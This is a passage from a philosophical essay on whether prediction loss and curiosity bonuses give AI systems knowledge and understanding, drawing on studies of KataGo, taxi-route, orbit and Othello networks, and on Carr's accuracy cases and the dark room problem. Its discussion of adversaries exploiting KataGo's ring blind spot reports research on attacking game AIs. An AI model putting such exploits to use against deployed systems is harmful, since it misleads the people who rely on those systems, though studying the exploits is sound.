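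They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent has the same strengths and weaknesses may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. This would support Nagel's view that exploration matters for knowledge, since AlphaZero and KataGo get no reward for reaching surprising positions. These experiments did not test whether a curiosity bonus would have led KataGo to discover the ring.

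Go may not be a special case. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play in seven game environments did badly when an adversary removed some of their moves, and that further training did not fix the problem. In poker, removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much harm as removing random ones in a small game, and 4.8 times as much in a larger one. However, removing legal moves changes the rules, so these failures are weaker evidence about whether the agents knew how to play the original game.

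### Whether KataGo's correct judgements are safe

Whether a judgement is safe depends on which situations count as close. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in the ring. If positions one stone apart count as close, and KataGo misjudges the complete ring, then even a correct judgement about the broken ring could easily have been wrong.

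Nagel defines closeness differently. No program can store every possible position separately, so it has to treat many as alike, and Nagel counts a state as close if AlphaZero groups it with the state it is in. By this definition the two rings may not be close, because KataGo's internal activity in one of its later layers differed clearly between them.

The definition can also count too many situations as close. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses a local method to determine whether a group can survive, and that this method fails for large groups. If so, the doomed ring may belong with thousands of ordinary groups that KataGo judges correctly. One error in that class would make all of those judgements unsafe, even those about groups that any beginner can see are secure. A more reasonable definition would require the program to be right about nearly all the states it groups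 together, although this leaves open how many mistakes are too many.

How close the possibility of error is also seems to depend on the opponent. People used KataGo as a playing partner from 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, they were the first to exploit the ring. KataGo judging a normal game in 2020 was like a tourist looking at a barn in ordinary countryside, but against a trained attacker it is more like the tourist in the district full of fake barn fronts. The same network with the same prediction loss might have knowledge in one game and lack it in the other.

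This is a problem for the idea that a low loss amounts to knowledge. The loss is an average over the situations researchers test, so a rare mistake hardly affects it. If one game in 100,000 contained a ring, and KataGo gave that game's winner a 1% chance, the mistake would add less than 0.0001 bits to its average loss per game. But if a ring could easily have formed in the game it is playing now, that mistake could be enough to deprive it of knowledge.

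Nagel's claim about AlphaZero is consistent with the attacks, since she says only that it knows the best move in many positions, particularly late in a chess game. The attacks cast more doubt on the claim that training naturally ends in knowledge. Training corrects an error only if the agent makes it during training, and KataGo became superhuman without making the error these attacks exploit often enough to correct it. Nine rounds of deliberate correction were not enough either. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program, so training may be able to end in knowledge, but ordinary self-play has not done so.

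A judgement isn't trustworthy just because it has lasted a long time. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes new analysis of openings on a small Go board. Most openings that KataGo had rated as draws kept that rating, but its ratings of some other variations changed a great deal from the 2024 version.

### Knowing how a coin landed

Someone can also come to know something without predicting better. Suppose someone tosses a coin you know is fair, covers it, and then shows you that it landed heads. You now know how it landed, and you are not right by luck, but you can't predict the next toss any better than before. Nagel likewise contrasts a coin flip, which has no consequences for the future, with clicking one of the yellow-stickered pens in the shock experiment, from which you learn how that pen will probably behave in future.

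Someone who equates coming to know with reducing loss can reply that an agent updates both its world model and its estimate of its present situation. The model's parameters contain what the agent has learned about how coins behave in general. Nagel gives the example of an agent facing one of two similar-looking doors that lead to different rooms. The agent has to use its earlier observations to work out which door it is facing, and it can do so without changing its general model of the building.

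Seeing the coin changes the agent's estimate of the present state but not the parameters. If the coin stays on the table, the agent can now predict what it will see when it looks again. Its expected loss was 1 bit before the first look and is close to zero before the second. So the knowledge reduces the loss on a second look but not on later tosses.

This is a good reply, and it shows a gap in the usual curiosity bonuses, which reward learning progress or information about the model's parameters. They would give the agent nothing for finding out how the coin landed. Engineers could instead reward the agent for information about the present state. That bonus would be closer to the curiosity of someone who wonders what is in an envelope, because the answer concerns one particular thing and may teach nothing general.

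The reply does not cover every case. Suppose the person picks up the coin straight after showing it to you and tosses it again. How it landed the first time now makes no difference to anything you will see. You still know it was heads, and you might remember it for years. An agent that keeps only what helps it predict or earn rewards would have no reason to remember the first toss, and Nagel says a useful model leaves out details that make no difference to success.

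You know how the coin landed on the first toss even if nobody ever asks you about it. If somebody did ask, remembering the toss would help you predict the right answer. But if every fact counts as useful for prediction because someone might mention it one day, then calling knowledge a reduction in loss no longer explains much about what knowledge is.

### A better forecast that settles nothing

The opposite can happen too. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days when they give rain a probability of 0.6, on 90% of the days when they say 0.9, and so on. Suppose it rains on 60% of days in some town, and a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day. Its average loss is

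−(0.6 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.42 bits

After more training, the model gives rain a probability of 0.6 every day, and its average loss falls substantially, to about 0.97 bits. But its forecast is still the same every day, so it doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. If you were curious whether it would rain tomorrow, the new forecast would leave you further from an answer than the old one seemed to.

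The model may still have come to know something. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that credences can be knowledge. On her view, a person can know that it will probably rain, and this knowledge need not consist in a full belief about some further fact, such as the objective chance of rain. This helps the case that reducing loss brings knowledge, because many world models produce only probabilities.

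If a probability can be known, a forecast of it can also be right by luck. Suppose a programming error fixed the second model's forecast at 0.6, and this happened to match the town's weather. Its loss would be just as low as if it had learned the figure from experience. But if the weather had been a little drier, the faulty model's forecast would still have been 0.6, whereas a model that learned from the records would have given a lower figure, so only the learned forecast has a good claim to be knowledge.

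Moss's view does less to connect falling loss with curiosity. Someone who knows that rain is likely tomorrow may still be curious whether it will rain. A better forecast can tell them how likely rain is, but it cannot satisfy that curiosity. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket can know that it will very probably lose and still be curious about the draw.

### Whether a model has beliefs at all

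The argument so far depends on the assumption that a trained network can be in states such as belief and knowledge. Nagel discusses the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues, who deny this. They take knowledge to be true belief for which the person can produce an explicit justification. Agents trained by reinforcement can't produce one, so they conclude that these agents do not gain knowledge and do not literally learn. They base their view of learning on school mathematics, where students show that they have learned a result by proving it. A system that could prove its results might pass this test, but AlphaZero, which produces only moves and numbers, would not.

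Nagel answers by citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner's remark that by this standard children "do not really learn how to walk, talk, or recognize objects". This is a strong objection to the standard, but it does not show that AlphaZero has beliefs, since learning to walk may mean acquiring a skill rather than coming to believe anything.

Nagel borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan between agents that store only how good each action is in each situation and agents that have a model of how situations lead to one another. Dayan compares what the first type stores to commands, and the model to a set of facts. A driver can change lanes out of habit at the sight of the usual exit sign, but if the radio reports that the exit is closed, the driver needs something like a map to choose another route. Nagel suggests that agents of the first type can know what to do, and that agents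 with a model can also know what is the case.

A world model therefore looks like a better candidate for beliefs than a set of habits. But in the design by Pathak and colleagues, the agent doesn't consult its world model when it chooses an action. It uses the model's predictions only to calculate the bonus, which gradually shapes the policy, so the predictions guide its actions only indirectly. Nagel counts a representation as mental because it guides what the agent does. By her criterion, the policy's tendency to open unfamiliar doors is a better candidate for being mental than the model's prediction of what is behind them. If an agent used its world model to plan, the predictions would guide its actions directly.

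*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) warns against judging machines by an inflated picture of human abilities. Critics point out, for example, that the Go program AlphaGo trained on over 160,000 human games and then played more than 100 million against itself, whereas its opponent, Lee Sedol, could have played at most 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from many more examples than common sense suggests. He aims to make the comparison fair, not to prove that networks are intelligent. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) applies a similar warning to language models and adds that exaggerating what they can do is a bias too.

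KataGo's blind spot doesn't show that it has no beliefs. People misjudge the lengths of lines in a familiar optical illusion, but we don't conclude that they never know how long anything is. KataGo is harder to correct than a person, since a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation. But that is a difference in how they learn, and it doesn't settle whether KataGo has a belief to correct.

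It may also be unclear what KataGo's belief would be about. When its network treats a doomed ring of stones as secure, we could say that it wrongly represents the ring as secure, or that it correctly represents some local pattern that happens to go with security in most games. Nagel suggests using another of Buckner's ideas, that a representation is about whatever it would come to indicate if the agent kept correcting its errors in the most likely way. Training on rings pushes KataGo towards judging them correctly, so on this theory it is probably representing security and getting it wrong.

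### Knowledge as reliably formed true belief

Many philosophers who reject Bringsjord's standard hold that knowledge is, roughly, true belief produced by a reliable process. Goldman developed the best-known version of this view in the 1970s. It seems well suited to machines, because reducing loss favours processes that usually give the right answer, and the view does not require the machine to explain its answers.

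The approach also avoids a dispute about whether machines can discover anything new. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses whether AI can generate new knowledge or can only fill in gaps between the examples it trained on. One of its cases is a move AlphaGo played in 2016 that went against centuries of conventional wisdom. If AlphaGo has beliefs and its way of rating moves is reliable, it could know that the move was good, however it arrived at the rating.

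It is hard to say which process has to be reliable. Conee and the philosopher Richard Feldman raised this as a general problem, and the ring is a clear example. When KataGo evaluates a ring, it is evaluating a Go position, which it does extremely well, and a large ring of stones, which it does badly. Both descriptions fit the same calculation. One could measure reliability over the positions KataGo encounters in training, since its loss is calculated on those. But then a program could become more reliable by avoiding difficult positions, much as an agent can lower its loss by staring at a blank wall.

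Reliability also differs from what Nagel requires. Suppose someone fills a network with random numbers and, by coincidence, it plays chess exactly as AlphaZero does. Its ratings would be as reliable and safe as AlphaZero's. Someone who asks only for reliability would have to say that, from its first game, the network knows which moves are best. Nagel would have to deny this, because the truth of the ratings does not explain why the network has them. If the network then played and trained for a year, and its ratings stayed the same because they kept leading to wins, she could say that it had come to know them, although its predictions had not improved.

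## Whether reducing prediction loss brings understanding

Two models can predict familiar cases equally well even if only one captures how things depend on one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a simple example. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that has no information about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

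Someone who understands a subject can usually say what would happen if part of it changed. Researchers therefore test predictive models on unfamiliar tasks, or look for relevant structure in their internal activity. Most of these models learned only to predict, without a curiosity bonus. The results are still relevant to curious machines, because a curiosity bonus changes what an agent observes but not its world model's objective, which is to reduce prediction loss.

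### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "southwest". The networks never saw a map and learned only to predict the next turn. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from random routes.

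All three networks nearly always predicted a legal turn. But if two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The network trained on random routes allowed the same continuations only about half the time, and the others at most a tenth of the time. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real map.

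In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-route network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect it from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They then edited this activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials, so it uses the map to choose its moves.

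The network makes most of its mistakes because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and it can mix them up when the signal for the current position is weak. This often happens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that makes up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

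This largely answers the criticism of the random-route network, but the other two networks did much worse. The first three rows of the table come from Vafa and colleagues, who replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns. The last two rows come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest in varying traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
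| Valid rides, 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 75% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections readable from internal activity | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection recoverable after a legal move | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

Without detours, the three networks look equally good. The two trained on efficient routes had learned the direction of their destination, which was enough for their usual routes, but little about how the streets connect. The random-route network also had the most training data, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the varying-traffic network had about fourteen times as much data as the shortest-route network and performed no better on detours.

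### Ellipses and forces

Newton explained Kepler's elliptical orbits with a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million adjustable settings on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits it had not seen.

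The researchers then gave the network some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. A network that already used forces to predict positions should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predicted forces, they got a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses, so it didn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

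Part of the problem was how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, in a simpler setting with one planet and a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

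A network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly in its activity (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). A network given only two past positions encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network fits a curve to the planet's path, as Kepler did, while the second computes a force, as Newton did. The first network still predicts better, because a longer record makes it less sensitive to noise.

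A lower prediction loss therefore need not bring a better grasp of causes. It is less clear from the experiment what leads a network to find them. Two successive positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, and predicting its next position then requires only the force, so the second network could hardly predict well without computing it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that such a network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

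The first network arguably understands something too. It can predict where a planet will be from the shape of its orbit, but it doesn't represent what that shape depends on, so it can't predict how the orbit would change if the sun were heavier.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello, where players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. A captured disc changes colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on such lists without showing it the board or the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves, even in games whose opening the researchers had left out of its training.

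Li and colleagues worked out the state of each square from the network's activity with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but only with a fairly complicated decoder. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler decoder worked if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both groups also showed that the network's representation of the board affects its predictions. When they edited the representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

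Later tests produced mixed results. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves during play. A network trained on computer-generated random games still played almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but even those boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to find the legal moves.

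These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network may contain a full representation of the board without relying on it when learning a new task. Nanda and colleagues also found that their network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. Training a network to predict moves does not separately reward it for tracking squares that don't affect those moves.

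Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic. In the championship network, even distant squares affected the predicted move, which they see as a sign that it grasped the board as a connected whole. The network's failure after unexpected moves makes this doubtful. Expert players choose moves with the whole board in mind, so a network could learn which distant squares tend to go with which expert moves without grasping why.

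### Learning a rule

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". It has state-of-the-world understanding if it represents facts and tracks changes, as the Othello network does. Principled understanding requires the network to find a rule that connects many facts.

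Their main example of the third kind is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and add them by combining the rotations.

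This example shows that training on prediction can lead to a grasp of how facts depend on one another. The network no longer needs to memorise each sum, and it can work out sums it has never seen. But its understanding is narrow. The clock always had 113 hours in training, so the network can't work out 55 + 71 on a clock with 100.

The network got all its training examples right before it could work out new sums. It learned the general method only when the researchers added a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions. So reducing the loss on training examples was not enough to make the network find the rule, and a low loss on them did not show that it had. Its performance on new sums was much better evidence.

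### Falling loss in language models

Developers of language models also measure prediction loss on text that the models have not trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI methods mostly use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki published the company's measurements of log-perplexity, which is the logarithmic score from the discussion of Tess, averaged over small pieces of text called tokens.

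The measurements cover 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own software that the company kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the figures as evidence that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is still producing gains.

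Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It also reports that models with losses below 0.8 had transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and that at about 0.76 they began to produce a steady stream of groundbreaking mathematical results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. A modest improvement in average prediction therefore accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

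New mathematics from a model is good evidence of understanding, because a proof has to show how its conclusion depends on other statements, and the model can't copy a new proof from its training data. It is therefore hard to maintain that better prediction only ever brings better curve-fitting. Curve-fitting may work for orbits because an ellipse is enough to predict everything in the data. But a large collection of text and code describes the same things in many ways, so a shortcut that works for one kind of passage may fail for another.

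OpenAI's figures don't test this explanation, however. They show that loss and ability changed together, but the newer models may also have improved for other reasons, such as better training after pretraining. The loss is also an average over one company's code, so it could hide large differences between models in rare cases, like those between the three taxi networks on routes with detours.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

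A world model may also be unavoidable for an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the choices of any sufficiently capable agent contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. This model estimates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

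The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. It can aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 pushes or more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A capable robot will choose whichever is more likely. If we repeat the offer with larger values of *k*, the robot will switch from the second goal to the first when *k* is around 70. We can therefore use the robot's choices to estimate how often the door opens, without looking inside the robot.

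The estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here *n* is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls below that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent. With *P* at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle 101 subgoals, and at most about 0.02 if it can handle 1,001.

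The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that may see only part of the state and sometimes choose at random, and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals. But an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model.

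Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

This goes well beyond the program that picks columns at random, because the model covers what would happen after each possible action. It may still fall short of understanding, since someone could memorise what every lever on a machine does without knowing how the machine works. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment. The theorem also concerns agents that are good at achieving goals, and an agent that collects a large curiosity bonus may not be good at that.

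### Acting and watching

Curiosity might help a machine understand causes by leading it to act. Richens and colleagues point out that even an ideal agent in their theorem need not know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. If two lamps are always both on or both off, each half the time, the left lamp might control the right one, or the right might control the left. A model that only observes the lamps has an expected loss of 1 bit per observation under either hypothesis, so reducing the loss does not favor either.

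Now suppose the agent can press a button that switches off the left lamp. If the left lamp controls the right one, both will go dark, but if the right lamp controls the left, the right one will still be on half the time. A model that assigned a high probability to the right lamp going dark would have a high loss whenever that lamp stayed on. An error bonus would then reward the agent for pressing the button again, and the model would learn from the results.

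Someone who watched a recording of the button presses could learn the same thing. Likewise, a curious agent's world model learns from the agent's observations just as it would from a recording of them. Acting improves the model only by changing what the agent observes. To find out whether curiosity brings more understanding, we should therefore compare a model trained on a curious agent's observations with models trained on equally many observations from random and goal-directed agents.

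In both the taxi and Othello experiments, networks trained on random behaviour coped better with unexpected changes than those trained on purposeful behaviour. If a taxi always takes the shortest route, the training data won't include where most of the other turns lead. These experiments suggest that varied actions help a model learn structure, but the networks didn't choose the actions they learned from, and none of the training data came from an agent with a curiosity bonus.

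Random behaviour also worked well partly because it could easily reach the situations the model had to learn about. A taxi can wander into any street, and a random Othello move still produces a legal position. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play hardly ever reaches the first reward, so a curious agent would probably give its model much more to learn from. But a bonus for prediction error might also keep the agent in front of a noisy television, where its model would learn very little.

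An error bonus can also run out before a model has learned about causes. An agent that could only watch the planets would soon get almost no bonus, because ellipses predict their paths well. If it could make the sun heavier, the planets would leave their old ellipses and the bonus would return.

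## Finding out the truth and making the world predictable

Agents can make the world easier to predict by changing it, which is a problem for views on which inquiry aims at accuracy. Suppose you want an accurate belief about where some birds will be next January. You could study their migrations, or build a sanctuary with so much food that they are sure to stay there. Either would improve your forecast, but only the first seems like a way of finding out where the birds go.

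The example comes from Carr's *Interventions in inquiry* (2025), which uses cases like it to argue that inquiry does not aim at accuracy as such.

### The biologist and the fire

In Carr's main case, a biologist finds an isolated patch of unusual plants and fungi. Its future is very hard to predict, because one species may overrun another or a new disease may arrive. The biologist can watch the patch or burn it to ash, which will stay ash forever.

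Suppose the patch has ten plant species, and the biologist gives each an even chance of surviving the next hundred years. A credence of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is more accurate) whether or not the species survives, so the expected total is 2.5. If years of watching would leave the biologist 0.8 confident in an answer for each species, and right about eight in ten, the expected total would fall to 10 × (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), or 1.6. After a fire, the biologist could be certain that all ten species were gone, and the total would be 0.

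So if inquirers ought to do whatever makes their future credences most accurate, the biologist ought to start the fire. Carr thinks the norms of inquiry plainly do not require this. People can gain accurate beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and Carr holds that only discovery matters to inquiry.

One might object that the fire reduces accuracy elsewhere, because the biologist would never learn how the patch would have developed and might miss evidence about general biological laws. Carr responds with a case in which the patch is so complex that watching it would reveal little about its development, and the biologist could learn the same laws from many similar patches. Carr admits that burning this patch then matters less. But on the accuracy view, the biologist is still *required* to burn it, which is hard to believe.

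Our reaction might also come from a dislike of destroying living things, so Carr adds a case about an urn of blue and white balls. You want to know the chance that a random draw will be blue. You could watch a series of draws, or pour in dye until every ball is blue and conclude that the chance is 1. The dye gives greater expected accuracy, but it is a strange way to investigate the urn.

Perhaps lighting a fire is not an act of inquiry. Eating a sandwich may improve a scientist's research, but few people would call that a scientific reason to eat it. Carr doubts that acts of inquiry form a distinct class, since almost everything we do gives us evidence. For example, we can learn that the salsa has not gone bad by eating a taco. Even if there is such a class, defenders of accuracy still have to explain why burning the patch falls outside it.

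### What defenders of accuracy and knowledge can say

The result about free evidence that Beddor relies on covers only evidence-gathering that leaves the facts unchanged, so it gives Tess a reason to open her history book but gives the biologist no reason to light a match. However, Beddor also holds that inquiry aims at the best possible credences, and the fire would produce excellent ones. To avoid Carr's conclusion, Beddor would have to add a similar restriction to the aim itself.

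Another option is to accept the conclusion. Carr notes that some philosophers already do this for beliefs that make themselves true, because they think it would be irrational to turn down a true belief they could have without giving anything up. They could say that burning the patch is best for accuracy and that the biologist refrains for other reasons. This position is consistent but less convincing about the urn, where it is hard to see what the other reasons would be.

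A more attractive reply is that the birdwatcher really wants to know where the birds will go *if left alone*, and building a sanctuary isn't a way to find that out. Carr considers this reply but prefers a theory that doesn't have to stipulate the real question in each case. The reply fits the bird case well, but "Where will the birds be next January?" is also an ordinary question, and people who ask it in those words don't usually think of building a sanctuary.

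Carr says the argument also applies to the view that inquiry aims at knowledge, which Whitcomb and Kelp defend, and to Falbo's view that it aims at improvement. After the fire, the biologist knows what has happened to all ten species, rather than merely being right by luck. If inquirers ought to do whatever brings them the most knowledge, it again follows that they ought to start such fires.

This is a good objection to a rule about what inquirers should do, but a weaker one to Whitcomb's account of curiosity. Whitcomb describes what satisfies a desire and does not claim that people should satisfy it by any available means. A farmer can satisfy hunger by eating the seed needed for next year's crop. Similarly, someone who wonders where the birds will be in January might satisfy that curiosity by luring them to a particular place, even though this would be a foolish way to do research.

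### Counting only what the inquirer cannot change

Carr describes an alternative called zetetic observationalism ("zetetic" means "to do with inquiry"), without endorsing or rejecting it. On this view, accuracy about a claim is valuable for inquiry only if nothing the inquirer could now do would change the chance that the claim is true. Claims about the past meet this condition, and so do many claims about what would happen if the inquirer acted in a particular way.

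The biologist could change whether the moss survives, so being right about that has no value of its own. But learning whether it would survive if nobody interfered is valuable. Watching the patch gives some evidence about this, and burning it gives almost none. The biologist already knew what a fire would do, so lighting one wouldn't teach them that either.

The view is compatible with experiments. The biologist changes the patch by introducing a new species, but can learn how that species affects the others. The biologist also learns that the new species has entered the patch, but this has no value for inquiry, because the biologist made it true.

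Carr acknowledges two drawbacks. First, learning the answer to your own question often has no value for inquiry in itself. Second, what is valuable to learn can depend on what the inquirer is able to do. Learning that the patch of moss will survive is valuable for a biologist who cannot affect it, but for one who could burn it, only learning what would happen without a fire is valuable. The two biologists would probably do the same research in practice, so this oddity seems tolerable.

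The other problem is that the restriction cannot apply to belief in general. Contradictory beliefs about your own plans are irrational, even though you control your plans. If accuracy about things you control had no value, concern for accuracy could not explain why those beliefs are irrational. Carr concludes that inquiry and belief would then have surprisingly different norms, although both seem to be about learning the truth.

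### The dark room

A similar problem affects predictive processing, a large family of theories on which the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experience. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea to all living things, which, on his account, persist by avoiding surprise. "Surprise" here means how improbable an experience is under the creature's model. This is the same quantity as the logarithmic prediction loss.

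*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) uses a conversation to discuss the objection that if animals want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Hunger would not necessarily drive them out. The philosopher Colin Klein points out that someone lying in the room could predict their hunger, since it would get steadily worse until they died.

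Friston replies that surprise depends on what a creature expects. If a person's model gives darkness at midday a probability of 1 in 1,000, a dark room at midday carries about 10 bits of surprise, even though the room never changes. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, it carries about 0.01 bits. The theory therefore predicts that people will leave dark rooms and cave animals will stay in them, as they do.

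In the same conversation, Thornton worries that this makes the theory true by definition, because some set of expectations will fit any behaviour. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. If we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, the prediction explains very little.

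They also point out that a mismatch between prediction and world can be removed by changing either one. A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking can make the prediction true by finding water, or can stop predicting it, which is often easier. A theory that mentions only the mismatch cannot determine which they will do. Carr finds the same gap in the accuracy view, which doesn't distinguish between beliefs coming to fit the world and the world coming to fit the beliefs.

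Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions are optimistic and hard to revise. The body keeps expecting enough glucose throughout a famine, so the animal looks for food. Other expectations are easier to revise. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics and then does badly may lower the expectation instead of studying harder. On their account, whether a creature changes the world or its prediction depends on how confident it is that it can bring about what it expects.

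In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay. They add that an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that you will get what you want, so the reply based on optimistic predictions relies on desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Pessimistic predictions also raise a problem. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash to prevent it, but a need to reduce prediction error should make them drink more. This is a strong objection because the person is trying to make their own prediction false.

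Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* that minds minimise error over the long term. Leaving the room brings more surprises now but allows better predictions later. Sun and Firestone answer that nobody has said how long the long term is. They also mention a dying patient who finally takes an exciting trip but will have little time to use any improvement in prediction.

Carr's example of the biologist raises another difficulty. A creature trying to reduce its long-term error might leave the dark room, but it might also burn the patch, because burnt ground would cause it no errors for the next hundred years. The mathematical version of Seth and colleagues' reply handles this better because it includes a separate term for expected information gain, which they say follows from the mathematics of planning ahead. This term favours watching the patch, since a fire with a predictable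 result provides almost no information. What the creature does would then depend on the balance between reducing error and gaining information, so a wish to avoid error is not enough to explain why it would leave the plants alone.

### Machines that seek familiar situations

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that do try to avoid surprise. As an agent acts, it keeps a statistical model of the situations it has met so far in that episode. Its reward for reaching a new situation *s* is

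reward = log *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the model gives to *s*. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so the agent does best by returning to familiar situations.

An agent can keep its world predictable by staying put if nothing happens unless it acts, so Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that change on their own. In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and pile up in increasingly varied patterns unless the player clears them. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and never let the pile reach the top, although it received no reward for the game score. Agents in a shooting game learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated human figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

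Agents with error bonuses or random network distillation did badly in these worlds, because both methods reward surprise and most surprises there were harmful. The agents built more and more unusual piles of blocks in *Tetris*, and made the figure jump off the cliff.

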